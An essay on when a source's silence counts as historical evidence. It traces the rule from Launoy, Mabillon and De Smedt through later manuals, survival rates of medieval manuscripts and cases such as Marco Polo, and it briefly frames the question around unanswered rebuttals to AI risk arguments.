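# When a source's silence counts as evidence: the historians' conditions, their probabilistic form, and the missing rebuttals to AI risk arguments

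## The historians' rule and where it came from

An argument from silence, or *argumentum ex silentio*, is an inference that something did not happen or does not exist, based on a source's failure to mention it. Historians use such arguments to test legends, date texts and judge what an ancient writer knew. Manuals of historical method discuss them, nearly always with a warning. People also reason this way about the present. Some hold, for instance, that AI risk arguments (arguments that advanced AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction) are probably sound because machine learning experts have published few careful rebuttals. Historians have argued since at least the seventeenth century about when to believe an inference from silence, and the conditions they proposed can be applied to any silent source.

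### The form of the argument

Suppose no chronicle from a certain period reports violent unrest in a region. That alone proves little, but if the chroniclers regularly recorded disturbances, including lesser ones, their silence starts to look like evidence that the region was calm. The French research laboratory ICAR introduces the argument with this case, and adds that the argument's value depends on how much documentation survives from the period and how good it is. ICAR's second example comes from the abbé Grégoire, who observed that Louis the Younger assembled his crusading army at Metz and that there is no mention of any outrage against the city's Jews. Since Metz had historiographers at the time, Grégoire thought the silence "worth a positive proof". This seems too quick, because the historiographers could have known of an attack on Jews and not thought it worth recording.

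The chapter *Argumentum e silentio* (1984) sets out the steps, where X is the source and y the alleged fact:

1. X makes no mention of y.
2. X would surely have known y, if y were true.
3. X would surely have mentioned y.
4. So y is not true.

Step 2, the knowledge condition, requires that the author would have known the fact if it were true. Step 3, the mention condition, requires that an author who knew the fact would have recorded it in the work in question.

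People often leave step 3 unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, discusses the letters of the apostle Paul, which contain no parables, no birth story and no trial of Jesus, although the later gospel writers recount much of this material. These omissions alone don't show that Paul knew little about Jesus's life, since he could have known things that he never put in a letter. The argument also needs the premise that Paul wrote extensively about Jesus and would have mentioned the major events had he known of them. It depends mostly on this premise, and Duncan concedes that it is hard to say what "would have mentioned" means.

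If y is already well attested, and X must have known it and ought to have mentioned it, one may instead conclude from X's silence that X concealed it. The 1984 chapter calls this the reverse argument. In the note *Arguments From Silence*, Brooks (2017), a scholar of early China, reasons this way about the evangelist Luke. Luke based his gospel on Mark's but left out the passages in which Mark refers to the Atonement, the doctrine that Jesus died to redeem others. In Acts, Luke never shows Paul preaching the doctrine either, although Paul's letters insist on it and Luke knew of them. Brooks infers that Luke did not want it in the tradition he was shaping.

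The direct and reverse arguments both start from four claims that cannot all be true: y happened, X would have known about it, X would have mentioned it if X knew, and X said nothing. Historians who use the direct argument conclude that y did not happen, while those who use the reverse argument keep y and reject the third claim, saying only that X ought to have mentioned it. Which claim a historian should reject depends on how good the evidence for y was before anyone noticed the silence, and this cannot be inferred from the silence itself.

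An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Unlike an argument from silence, it requires no witness in a position to know, and someone could make it even if nobody had ever looked into the matter, which is why textbooks class it as a fallacy. The distinction between the two is not perfectly sharp, however. Douglas Walton, a theorist of argument whom Duncan discusses, treats the argument from silence as a variant of the argument from ignorance. In one of Walton's examples, the FBI searches for evidence that a certain Mr X is a communist, finds none, and concludes that he probably is not one. The conclusion is reasonable because the search was extensive. A thorough search gives the FBI the same thing a well-informed chronicler gives the historian, a reason to expect that the evidence would have turned up if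 there had been any. Without that reason, both would be arguing from ignorance alone.

Duncan also notes that the two works on fallacies he considers indispensable, Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations* and Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies*, both discuss the argument from ignorance but never explicitly mention the argument from silence. He takes this as a sign that neither author thought it a fallacy, or at least not one worth discussing, and he knows that this is itself an argument from silence. He trusts Hamblin's silence more than Aristotle's, but Hamblin may have considered the argument from silence already covered under the argument from ignorance.

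### Launoy, Mabillon and De Smedt

The early dispute over the "negative argument", as scholars then called it, developed alongside a dispute about saints. Jean de Launoy (1603–1678), a Paris theologian and historian, was nicknamed *dénicheur des saints*, roughly "the man who turns saints out of their niches". According to the biographical entry *Launoi, John De*, the learned guests at his house every Monday agreed in condemning such legends as the mission of Dionysius the Areopagite to France and the voyage of Lazarus and Mary Magdalen to Provence. Launoy attacked the Provençal legend in print in 1641. Jean-Baptiste Guesnay, a Jesuit born in Aix-en-Provence, defended it in print in 1643 and again, under a pseudonym, in 1647.

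Charles de Smedt (1831–1911), a Belgian Jesuit, described the difficulty such legends pose for critics in his article on historical criticism for the *Catholic Encyclopedia* (1908), which New Advent reproduces. A story that left no trace in any contemporary writing or monument suddenly appears centuries after the supposed event, and everyone repeats it, often in minute detail. Nobody close to the event confirms or denies it, so a critic who wants to use the early writers against the story has only their silence.

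According to De Smedt, Launoy's rule was that if every writer over a period of about two centuries is silent about an alleged fact, their silence is sufficient proof that the alleged fact is false. Launoy wrote a treatise on the argument from silence, *De auctoritate negantis argumenti dissertatio* ("On the authority of the negative argument"), and its enlarged second edition (Paris, 1662) runs to 289 pages. Jean-Baptiste Thiers published a reply the same year, according to Online Books Page's *More about Jean Baptiste Thiers*. Launoy wrote an appendix, and a further answer, the *Defensio adversus Io. de Launoy appendicem ad dissertationem de auctoritate negantis argumenti*, followed in 1664.

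Historians regard the Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon (1632–1707) as the founder of palaeography (the study of old handwriting) and diplomatics (the study of charters and other official documents). He went nearly to the opposite extreme, holding that nobody could use the negative argument without having every work by every author from the time of the event. No one has all those works for any ancient or medieval period, so his condition nearly bans the argument in practice.

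De Smedt thought both men were wrong. He had already written a book on method, *Principes de la critique historique* (1883), and in the encyclopedia article he set out two principles that, in his view, the great critics had always followed when they used the argument successfully. First, the author whose silence they cited would have to have known of the fact "had it really occurred as related". Second, knowing of it, he would have mentioned it "in the work before us".

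The phrase "as related" means that the silence counts against the event as the story presents it. A legend in which a whole city turns out to greet a saint may be false even if some obscure traveller did once land there. The phrase "in the work before us" ties the argument to a particular book with a particular subject, which answers Mabillon. A single work can support a sound negative argument if its author was bound to know the fact and the work was bound to include it, even if every other book from the period is lost.

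Launoy's two centuries fail for a related reason. It may well be that none of the writers in those two hundred years had a subject that obliged them to mention the fact, in which case adding more of them does not strengthen the argument. The best critics had in fact relied on the general silence of historians over long periods, but De Smedt answered that they did so for periods that several historians had already described with care, and about events so public and important that neither ignorance nor deliberate omission could explain the silence of them all. Those cases satisfied the two principles, and the length of time added nothing to the argument. Where few writings survive, De Smedt held that universal silence shows only that the story has no positive evidence behind it beyond a tradition of uncertain origin. He thought it illegitimate to conclude from this that the story is false.

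De Smedt held that when no doubt remains about either principle, a writer's silence is equivalent to a formal denial. He compared it to a court case in which honourable witnesses, who would certainly have known of an alleged fact if it were true, tell the judge that they know nothing of it, and the court rightly treats their evidence as proof that the allegation is false. De Smedt admitted that these witnesses say outright that they know nothing, whereas a historian has to infer this from a writer's silence, but he did not think the difference was substantial. It is arguably larger than he allowed. The witnesses have been asked about the alleged fact, which largely satisfies the mention condition, but nobody asked the chronicler, so the historian has to establish by other means that the chronicler would have mentioned it.

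De Smedt also rejected the view that an argument from silence can never prevail against an explicit text. Strong defends something close to that view in *The Argument from Silence*. He argues that a little positive testimony, if nothing contradicts it, outweighs a great deal of silence, and that a second witness who did not see an event cannot cancel out a first who did. De Smedt pointed out that courts often doubt or reject one eyewitness because another, equally well placed to see and hear, noticed nothing. Strong is surely right about a second witness who was looking the other way. But his condition that nothing contradict the positive testimony assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether a well-placed witness's silence can contradict it.

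### Later versions of the rule

Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos took a more pessimistic view of the argument from silence in their *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), a French manual. According to WS Project's *Seeing History*, its Chinese translation was used to train academic historians in China until the mid-twentieth century. Langlois and Seignobos began with the argument's unstated assumption that if an event had occurred, some existing document would mention it. For this to hold without restriction, somebody must have observed and written down every fact, and every record must have survived. They therefore added a requirement, here called the survival condition, that a record, once made, would have lasted and been found. They also limited the argument to a few clearly defined cases.

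Gilbert Garraghan's *A Guide to Historical Method* (1946) returns to two conditions very close to De Smedt's. It must be certain that the writer would have known of the fact, and certain that he would have mentioned it if he knew. When both conditions hold, Garraghan says, the argument proves its point with "moral certainty", the kind of certainty on which a reasonable person acts, rather than logical proof. He disliked the older name "negative argument" because it suggests that the source explicitly denies something. Scriptural Mormonism's *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence* (2024) reprints the relevant passages.

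Garraghan states the conditions more specifically than De Smedt. His knowledge condition requires that the fact was of some importance, easily knowable, and certain to reach the writer directly or indirectly. His mention condition requires that suppressing the fact would have harmed the writer by damaging his reputation, injuring his family, party or church, or helping his enemies. This second requirement is odd. The chroniclers who noted every disturbance in their region may have had no personal stake in doing so, but their silence is still informative because they routinely recorded such events.

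John Lange's "The Argument from Silence" (1966) bases the mention condition on the document's purpose. As Duncan reports them, Lange's preconditions are that there is an extant document, or something that functions as one, that does not mention the event; that its author intended to list every event of that class; and that the author could not have overlooked the event if it had occurred. Duncan describes these conditions as relatively relaxed, and they are less strict than the view, which Lange rejected, that the argument must be conclusive in every case. But the demand for an exhaustive list is severe, and Paul's letters and most narrative history would fail it. Lange held that historians have to judge each case separately, and that the argument is never conclusive, only suggestive. He hoped that a historian and a "probability logician" would one day work out guidelines for assessing its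 strength. Timothy McGrew took up that task in 2014, and *Religion and Arguments from Silence* continues it, using a Victorian attack on the Christian gospels as its test case.

Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier, in *From Reliable Sources* (2001), count a source's silence as evidence only if its author was in a position to have the information and claimed to be giving a complete account. Even then, they consider the evidence merely presumptive, because authors observe all kinds of events and record those that seem important to them.

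| Version | What it adds to De Smedt's two principles | What it drops or weakens | What the silence is then worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Smedt (1908) | (the starting point) | (the starting point) | A formal denial, if both principles are beyond doubt |
| Langlois and Seignobos (1898) | No lost document may have mentioned the fact | Use outside a few defined cases | Conclusive in those cases, usually nothing elsewhere |
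| Garraghan (1946) | The fact was important and easy to learn; suppressing it would have harmed the author | Writers with no stake in the matter | Moral certainty |
| Lange (1966) | The author meant to list every event of the kind | Any claim to certainty; any general rule of assessment | A suggestion, to be judged case by case |
| Howell and Prevenier (2001) | The author claimed to give a complete account | "Must have known" becomes "was in a position to know" | Presumptive evidence |

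The later authors mostly set stricter conditions on the document and draw weaker conclusions from its silence. They are not five independent sources for the rule, though. Duncan remarks that Lange's article depends heavily on Garraghan, and Garraghan's two conditions are almost a paraphrase of De Smedt's. De Smedt himself warned that ten or twenty writers who copy one author add nothing to that author's authority. The rule therefore has to be judged by the reasons for it, since its repetition in so many manuals adds little support.

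### What "valid" means here

When Garraghan writes that the argument must meet two conditions "to be valid", he uses the word as historians commonly do, to mean that the argument deserves weight. Logicians use it more narrowly, to mean that the conclusion cannot be false if all the premises are true. Whether the premises are true is a separate question. The strict form of the argument from silence is valid in the logicians' sense. If K stands for "X knew of y" and M for "X mentioned y in this work", the premises are "if y, then K", "if K, then M" and "not M". The second and third premises imply that X did not know of y, and this, together with the first premise, implies that y did not happen. Each step is an instance of *modus tollens*, the rule that if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false.

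The weakness is in the two "if" premises, which are claims about what a particular person would have done in circumstances that may never have arisen. In his article's discussion of conjecture, De Smedt explains well why such claims are seldom certain. He says that history deals with the actions of free beings, and that the regularities in those actions are far less dependable than physical laws. He therefore advises great caution in judging what someone "must have done", since accidents now unknown to us may have intervened. Both of his principles for the negative argument are judgments of this kind. It is hard to see how all doubt about them could be removed, and any remaining doubt also applies to the conclusion.

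The most famous argument from silence in fiction shows how easily this happens. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", somebody takes a racehorse from its stable at night and the stable's dog does not bark. Sherlock Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. The inference holds if the dog was sure to notice a stranger and sure to bark at one. But as Duncan points out, the dog might have been asleep, or drugged as the stable boy was, or busy with food that the thief had brought. The witnesses might have missed a bark, or lied about it. Holmes infers even the dog's silence from the fact that nobody mentions a bark, so one argument from silence rests on another. He turns out to be right, but he has not checked any of this.

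Duncan concludes that we should assess arguments from silence by the perceived authority of the person making them and the audience's willingness to accept that authority. Watson and the police inspector let the inference pass because Holmes makes it. This is a plausible description of how these arguments succeed, and an expert who has seen many similar sources may well be the best judge of whether one of them would have mentioned something. It is less satisfactory as a standard, because an expert's confidence is worth relying on only if the expert has good grounds for thinking the two conditions hold, and others can ask to hear those grounds.

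### Whether the argument is ever legitimate

Some historians would rather not use arguments from silence at all. Errietta Bissa, a classicist, says in a book on governments and foreign trade in archaic and classical Greece that "arguments from silence are not valid". This may be sensible advice for her own period, since De Smedt says something similar about ages from which few writings survive. It is much harder to defend as a rule for all of history. Lange observed that if we demanded conclusive proof, we would have to discard many historical arguments that nearly everyone finds reasonable.

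Brooks has a more fundamental reply to the idea that such arguments are invalid in principle. If something did not exist at a certain time and place, the record's silence is the only evidence its non-existence can leave there. Roman writers, for example, did not record that their armies had no gunpowder. A historian who refused to learn anything from silence could never conclude from written records that a society lacked a technology, custom or belief, unless someone at the time happened to remark on its absence.

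This seems right, and it is enough to defeat a blanket ban. But it does not make silence good evidence in any given case, because sources can also omit things that existed. Brooks gives a dozen reasons why a text might fail to mention something real, from familiarity to political danger. He considers an absence more telling when it has a sharp boundary, so that an idea appears only in texts after a certain date, or when something else stands where the missing thing should be. The early chapters of the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, do not mention the Chinese Classics. Those chapters may be too short for that to mean much, but Brooks finds it significant that they show Confucius arguing directly from principle instead of appealing to antiquity.

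Other cases persuade most people who know the material. The Jerusalem and Babylonian Talmuds are two great compilations of Jewish law and commentary. The editors of each mention the other community but don't mention having its Talmud. Louis Jacobs, a scholar of Judaism, thought it inconceivable that they could have had it and said nothing about it, and most scholars believe that the two works developed independently. The argument is strong partly because editors who had the other Talmud would have known about it. The knowledge condition is therefore met automatically, and the historian has to defend only the mention condition.

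## Checking that the source is silent and that a record would have reached us

Jacobs could argue from the silence of the two Talmuds because both survive and scholars have read them closely for centuries, so nobody seriously doubts that the mention is missing. Many other arguments from silence are weaker because someone has looked in only a few places before reporting that there is nothing to find.

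### Silences that turn out to be false

A modern reader can overlook a mention that is on the page. Brooks points out that an author may allude to a thing without naming it, use a name we no longer recognise, or write a familiar name in an unfamiliar form. A search for the expected word will miss such mentions. Anyone checking whether AI risk arguments have gone unanswered has the same difficulty, since a critic may attack an argument under another name.

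The text may also be incomplete. Mary Shelley at first published only the milder poems of her late husband Percy, and the first edition of his letters omitted any mention of his affairs. Later editors printed the rest. A reader who took that first edition for the whole correspondence could have wrongly inferred that he had none.

Other silences are false because the search stopped too early. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, describes an 1890s dispute about erratics, boulders that differ from the local rock. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them. Henry Howorth suggested in *Nature* that Danish pirates had brought some of England's erratics as anchors, and he asked where the glacier's terminal moraine was. A terminal moraine is the bank of debris a glacier leaves at its furthest advance. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that geologists had already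 identified a possible one.

Sheppard added that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", a remark he credited to the geologist Dugald Bell. The history of this saying is a small example of the problem. *Inference from absence* (Wallach 2019) attributes it to the astronomer Martin Rees, who was born decades after Sheppard printed it. The earliest use found so far is from 1895, but an older one may turn up.

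### Silent texts and missing documents

Suppose a legend says that a king visited a monastery in 950. If the monastery's annals for that year survive and list less important visitors, their silence about the king is good evidence against the legend. If the annals burned, the absence of any mention shows very little, however many chronicles from distant kingdoms a historian reads. People say "the sources are silent" in both cases, which makes the cases easy to confuse.

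Langlois and Seignobos insisted on this distinction, holding that only the silence of a document in which the fact would naturally appear could be conclusive. One of their examples is the *Notitia dignitatum*, a late Roman register that covered all the provinces of the Empire. They inferred that a province missing from the register did not exist at the time. As with De Smedt's principles, the loss of other documents does not weaken the inference.

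When no surviving document deals with the matter, the argument needs the survival condition, that a record would have reached us, and its strength depends on how much has been lost. Langlois and Seignobos concluded that historians should use it less often when more documents have been lost, and therefore much less often for antiquity than for the nineteenth century.

A damaged text can fall between the two cases. A chronicle may survive, for example, but be missing the pages for the relevant year.

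Some historians had tried to avoid the difficulty by assuming that lost documents contained nothing interesting, since otherwise someone would have kept them. Langlois and Seignobos replied that the preservation of a manuscript is a matter of pure chance. They were right to reject the assumption, but some losses are deliberate. According to Smithsonian Magazine, there may once have been thousands of Mayan bark-cloth books, but fewer than five survive because conquistadors and Catholic monks burned the rest. Deliberate destruction weakens an argument from silence more than random loss does, because it can remove exactly those records that would have mentioned the fact.

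### How much has been lost

The historian David Henige, whom Wallach quotes, says that people can read about a past event only if somebody witnessed and recorded it, the record lasted, and somebody found and understood it. Henige calls the resulting degree of disappearance "phenomenally high".

There are only rough estimates of how much ancient literature survives. *The Lost Books of Photios’ Bibliotheca* (History for Atheists, 2017) gives the usual guess as about ten percent. The historian Richard Carrier calculates two percent or less, and possibly under one percent. Aeschylus was among the most famous authors of his age, yet only seven of his plays survive out of probably more than 80, or roughly eight percent. The two overall estimates differ by a factor of five or more, but either implies that a given ancient work is probably lost.

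Medieval literature allows a better estimate. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, studied heroic and chivalric stories, such as the romances about King Arthur, in six languages. Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?* traces the idea to a conversation in which Folgert Karsdorp compared lost literature to the species that ecologists fail to see when they survey an area. Ecologists have statistical methods for estimating how many species they missed, and the researchers applied one of these to manuscripts:

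1. They treated each story as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as one sighting. This gave 799 stories in 3,648 manuscripts.
2. They counted the stories known from exactly one manuscript (326) and from exactly two (143).
3. They estimated the number of stories with no surviving manuscript by squaring the first count and dividing by twice the second: 326² / (2 × 143) ≈ 372.
4. They added these to the known stories, which gives about 1,171 in all. The 799 survivors are about 68 percent of that total.

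The idea behind step 3 is that if many stories survive in only one copy, many others were probably lost entirely. To derive the formula, suppose there were N stories, each with the same average number λ of surviving copies, and that copies survive at random. The expected numbers of stories with zero, one and two surviving copies are then Ne^(−λ), Nλe^(−λ) and Nλ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the second expression and dividing by twice the third gives the first. If some stories were more likely to survive than others, the formula gives too low a number, so 372 is a minimum for the number of lost stories.

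An extension of the method estimates how many more manuscripts one would need to see before every missing story had appeared. It implies that there were once about 40,600 manuscripts, of which nine percent survive. Book historians had reached a similar figure for ordinary manuscripts, about seven percent, by checking medieval library catalogues against what still exists. For more expensive books they found that about 20 percent survive, further evidence that survival is not pure chance.

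| Language | Stories surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|
| English | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| Dutch | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| French | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Icelandic | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| German | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Irish | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| All six | 68.3% | 9.0% |

The gap between the two columns matters for arguments from silence. If a fact was recorded in only one manuscript, and manuscripts of that kind survive at nine percent, we have about a one in eleven chance of still being able to read it. If it was recorded in 35 manuscripts, the estimated average per story, and each had an independent nine percent chance, at least one would survive about 96 percent of the time. The actual survival rate for stories is well below that, partly because copies were spread unevenly across stories. Kestemont and colleagues find that French literature was vulnerable because it had a long tail of stories with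 few copies, while Irish and Icelandic copies were distributed more evenly. Copies kept in the same library could also burn together, so their chances of survival were not independent.

It would be a mistake to apply these percentages directly to chronicles, charters or private letters, because the researchers leave open whether their estimates carry over to other kinds of material. They also distinguish manuscripts that have been destroyed from those that nobody has yet recovered, for example because a library catalogued them badly. Some records that are missing now may therefore still turn up. Binders cut up old parchment to strengthen the spines of new books, and one Norse fragment survives because somebody used it to stiffen a bishop's mitre.

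### "I would have heard about it by now"

For recent events, the obstacle is usually delay or inattention rather than decay. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in *Relying on Others* (2010), asks when a person can know that something has not happened because no report of it has reached them. Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, sets out Goldberg's five conditions, which Goldberg considers jointly sufficient for knowledge. One of Palermos's own examples is someone who has had the radio on for the last 20 minutes, has heard no report of a protest in the city centre, and concludes that there is none. The conditions apply to this listener as follows:

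1. Source existence: some group in the community is disposed to report on such matters. A local station with a newsroom qualifies, while a station that broadcasts only music does not.
2. Reliable coverage: the source reliably uncovers and publicises the truth about such matters. The station must learn of most protests in the centre and consider them worth reporting, including small ones if the listener means to rule those out too.
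3. Sufficient interval: the source has had enough time to discover the event and report it by the time the listener expects to hear.
4. Silence: the listener has in fact encountered no such report.
5. Receptivity: the listener would have come across a report if the source had made one. Someone who left the room during the bulletin fails this condition, and so might someone who heard only that a certain street was closed.

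The third condition looks doubtful in the radio case, which Palermos presents as an instance of knowledge. If the station broadcasts news every half hour, 20 minutes of silence is almost no evidence about whether a protest began ten minutes ago. The delay grows when several people or agencies have to relay the news. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, discuss Axel Gelfert's point that a national news agency may depend on a global one, which depends on reporters in the field. The listener hears nothing if any of them fails to pass the report on.

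The first two conditions roughly correspond to the historians' knowledge and mention conditions, and the third and fifth correspond to the survival condition. But silence about a protest becomes more informative over the following hours, as reports have time to arrive, while silence about a medieval riot becomes less informative over the centuries, as the documents that might have mentioned it decay.

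### When an empty search is informative

Dugald Bell did not follow the saying that Sheppard credited to him. In 1897 he argued against the theory that the sea had once covered the land and floating ice had dropped the erratics. Bell wrote that a sea that high would have left traces in innumerable places, and he attributed the few alleged traces to some other cause. Brewer sees no contradiction, because Bell thought such a sea would have left abundant evidence that was easy to find.

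Wallach shows how much the expected abundance matters by comparing types of search. His model uses three probabilities. The first, p, is the probability that a trace is there to be found if people lived at a site in the period in question. The second, α, is the probability that searchers detect a trace if there is one. The third, q, is the probability that a stray trace is there even though nobody lived at the site in that period. The likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable an empty search is if the site was uninhabited than if it was inhabited, is then

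(1 − αq) / (1 − αp).

Settled people leave great quantities of pottery and stone, so Wallach sets p at 1. For a careful excavation he takes α as 0.8 and q as 0.1, which gives a ratio of 0.92 / 0.20, or 4.6. For a single survey on foot, α may be only 0.2, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. For fossils, with α at 0.1, it is 1.1, so failing to find one barely matters. The ratio rises steeply as detection approaches certainty. If sieving the soil raised α to 0.95, the ratio would be about 18.

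Repeating a weak search helps if the searches don't all miss the same things. Four independent surveys on foot would together give a ratio of about 2.3. But if the remains lie under a metre of soil, four such surveys are hardly better than one.

A well-known case is Et-Tell, a mound that scholars in the early 1930s generally identified with the biblical city of Ai. The archaeologist Judith Marquet-Krause found remains there from earlier and later periods, but essentially none from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. This convinced many of her contemporaries that the conquest of Ai described in the Book of Joshua had not happened, and a larger excavation 30 years later confirmed her result. The excavators did find a few sherds that might belong to the missing periods, but archaeologists set them aside as out of context. That is often reasonable, because soil and rubbish move around, but it also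 lets archaeologists protect a conclusion they already hold.

Wallach acknowledges that such arguments have limits. Nomads carry little and leave little behind. Archaeologists have searched extensively for the camps of Khoe herders in southern Africa, including in areas where historical writers reported them, and found none. Papyrus and other organic materials usually rot. Finding nothing at some sites is also weak evidence about a whole continent. Many excavated sites in the Americas contained nothing older than about 13,500 years, so for years archaeologists believed that nobody had arrived earlier. Discoveries at other sites strongly challenged this. For written history, Wallach thinks such arguments have the best prospects where archives of routine records are intact.

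Brewer accepts that finding nothing is strong evidence when a search was very likely to find something, but considers this account incomplete. Brewer's example is the debate over when plate tectonics began. Certain rocks, such as blueschist, may form only where one plate slides beneath another, and apart from a few disputed cases they are missing from the record before about one billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics had not begun before then. Others reply that older examples may have eroded, or that a hotter Earth did not produce them. Brewer doubts that geologists can ever strongly expect to find evidence from so long ago, but argues that they should still treat its absence as evidence, because doing so leads them to investigate how such rocks form and are destroyed.

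This is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't a reason to believe the conclusion. Stern doesn't rely on it. He argues that the evidence would have survived, which is what the ordinary account requires. One of his arguments is that erosion should affect the different kinds of telltale rock differently, so if it had destroyed most of them, their frequencies would not rise and fall together over time, but they do. He also argues that evidence of plate movement survives from around two billion years ago and from the last billion years, so it should have survived from the time between. Brewer notes that some catastrophe in between could have destroyed everything. Still, historians can adapt Stern's second argument by checking whether comparable records survive from just before and just after the silence.

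### Reporting a search

A reader can only judge a silence if the person reporting it says how the search was done. The following steps cover most cases:

1. State the claim and what would have counted as a mention, including the alternative names, spellings and languages tried.
2. List the texts, editions, archives or sites searched, with dates, and name any obvious places left out. Word the result as "no mention found in" those places.
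3. Note missing leaves, expurgated editions and uncatalogued material.
4. Try the same search on similar items already known to be there. If it finds only four out of ten, it could easily have missed the one in question.
5. Say whether a surviving text is silent where the fact would naturally appear, or whether no relevant document survives. In the second case, give a survival rate for that kind of document, or say that none is known.
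6. Report stray finds and doubtful mentions, with the reasons for discounting them.

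## Checking that the author would have known

To satisfy the knowledge condition, a historian who argues from a chronicle's silence about a battle must show that people at that time and place could have learned of the battle, that the news would have reached the chronicler, and that he would have understood it. A chronicler who hears that soldiers burned a village may not realise that they were fleeing a battle a day's march away.

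People often skip this work by pointing out that the author was educated, held high office or lived nearby. None of these is enough.

### Augustine and the ban on second bishops

In the encyclopedia article that New Advent reproduces, De Smedt criticised writers who assume that an educated person living soon after a public event must have known of it. His counterexample is Augustine of Hippo, one of the most learned Christians of antiquity. In the 390s Augustine became bishop of Hippo alongside the aged Valerius, who still held the office. About seventy years earlier, in 325, the Council of Nicaea had forbidden a city to have two bishops at once. (The ban is in the council's eighth canon, which De Smedt misnumbers as the sixth.)

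In *Letter 213*, a record of a church meeting in 426, Augustine tells his congregation that neither he nor Valerius knew of the ban at the time. He was naming the priest Eraclius as his successor, and said Eraclius would remain a priest for the time being to avoid the censure that Augustine himself had incurred.

Few people had better reason to know this rule than these two, who both held the office it governed and were about to break it. If the canons of Nicaea had been lost, a historian might have argued that the ban never existed, because a bishop as learned as Augustine would never have defied it. We know this argument would be wrong only because Augustine happened to mention his ignorance thirty years later. Most people never record what they once did not know, so such cases are probably much more common than the few examples in the manuals suggest.

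Garraghan gives a second example in the passages that Scriptural Mormonism reprints. Around 405, Augustine knew nothing of the Synod of Sardica, an orthodox church council held in about 343. Yet he knew of the rival council that the Arians, the opposing party in the Church, held nearby at the same time, and of the polemical works of Athanasius and Hilary, which often mention Sardica. So even when an author clearly knew of a book, a historian cannot assume that he knew what was in it.

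This still seems to be a problem in modern times, although De Smedt and Garraghan both thought it mainly affected earlier ages. They reasoned that everyone now soon hears of an important event. But slow communications can hardly explain Augustine's ignorance, since news had had seventy years to travel from Nicaea to Hippo. Even after a fact is published, a particular person still has to come across it, and this applies to machine learning researchers too.

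### Roman poets and the Christians in their city

Living near something does not guarantee knowing about it either. The classicist Timothy Barnes gives the example of Martial and Juvenal, who wrote about life in Rome around AD 100. Both poets mock Jews, but neither makes any identifiable allusion to Christians, who had by then lived in the city for about half a century, since the reign of Claudius (41–54).

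Barnes explains that most inhabitants of the Empire at that date were either unaware of the Christians among them or uninterested in them. If Martial was unaware of them, the knowledge condition fails. If he had heard of them but did not care, the knowledge condition holds but the mention condition fails. The poems don't show which is true. One reason outsiders might not have known, according to the theologian Peter Lampe, is that Roman Christians avoided revealing their faith to people who might denounce them. The poets might also have met Christians and taken them for Jews.

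### Frances Wood's case against Marco Polo

The best-known modern dispute of this kind is over whether the Venetian Marco Polo reached China. According to his *Description of the World*, he spent 17 years in the service of Qubilai (Kublai Khan), the Mongol ruler of China. He is supposed to have dictated the book to a romance writer named Rustichello in a Genoese prison in 1298. In *Did Marco Polo Go to China?* (1995), Frances Wood, who headed the British Library's Chinese department, argued that he probably got no further than his family's trading posts in Constantinople and on the Black Sea. De Rachewiltz notes in *F. Wood's did Marco Polo go to China?* that various writers had made most of her arguments since the early nineteenth century. Several of the arguments concern things the book doesn't mention, including the Great Wall, tea and foot-binding.

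Wood's argument differs slightly from the chronicle case, because nobody doubts that people in China drank tea. She reasons that anyone who had spent 17 years there would have known about tea and mentioned it, so Polo's silence suggests that he was never there. Here the knowledge condition is that Polo would have come across tea if he had been in China. The condition can fail because the thing he left out did not yet exist, or because someone in his position would not have come across it.

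In a sympathetic review of Wood's book in Education About Asia (1999), Laxman Satya reports that Wood considered the Great Wall Polo's most glaring omission, since he claimed to have come overland and so must have passed through it. Jackson (1998), in *Marco Polo and his 'Travels'*, replies that the Wall almost certainly did not exist yet. North China had walls, but the continuous structure that tourists visit apparently dates from the sixteenth century. Wood knew about this difficulty. According to the South China Morning Post's *Did Marco Polo make it to China?*, which appeared before her book, she thought Polo would have had to cross the Wall even though it was then only an earthen mound.

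She also pointed out that some much older Chinese fortifications survive. T. H. Barrett, a historian of China and a former classmate of hers, replied in his London Review of Books review of the book that this is like citing Stonehenge to prove that everything substantial built since must still exist. Non-Chinese peoples had controlled north China for centuries before Polo's journey and had no motive to maintain old Chinese walls. Some walls more recent than those now on show have disappeared entirely. Wood's earthen mound may have existed in places, but it is much less clear that a traveller would have recognised eroded earth as a great monument.

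Wood has a better case with tea. Satya notes that people in China had drunk it for more than a thousand years and that markets everywhere sold it, including those of Hangzhou, which Polo's book describes at length. Wood adds that officials would have taken Polo to teahouses, since "the Chinese did not entertain at home". Rossabi, in *Did Marco Polo Really Go To China?*, replies that the Mongols preferred other drinks and that Polo had little contact with the Chinese. Jackson agrees. Qubilai's government employed foreigners partly to depend less on Chinese officials, and Jackson thinks Polo never learned Chinese. Polo's book wrongly explains the title of the Mongol general Bayan as "a hundred eyes", apparently because his name sounds like the Chinese words for that. Jackson thinks only someone who had been in China could have made this kind of mistake.

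Barrett can believe that Polo "never touched a drop" of tea. Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit with many friends among the China missionaries, was so suspicious of tea that they had to talk him into trying it. This might explain why Polo didn't drink tea, but he could still have known about it. Someone who spent 17 years in China and took an interest in the revenues of Hangzhou would very likely have seen a teahouse or heard of the tea trade. The knowledge condition probably holds, and Wood's critics would do better to argue that Polo or Rustichello did not think tea worth including.

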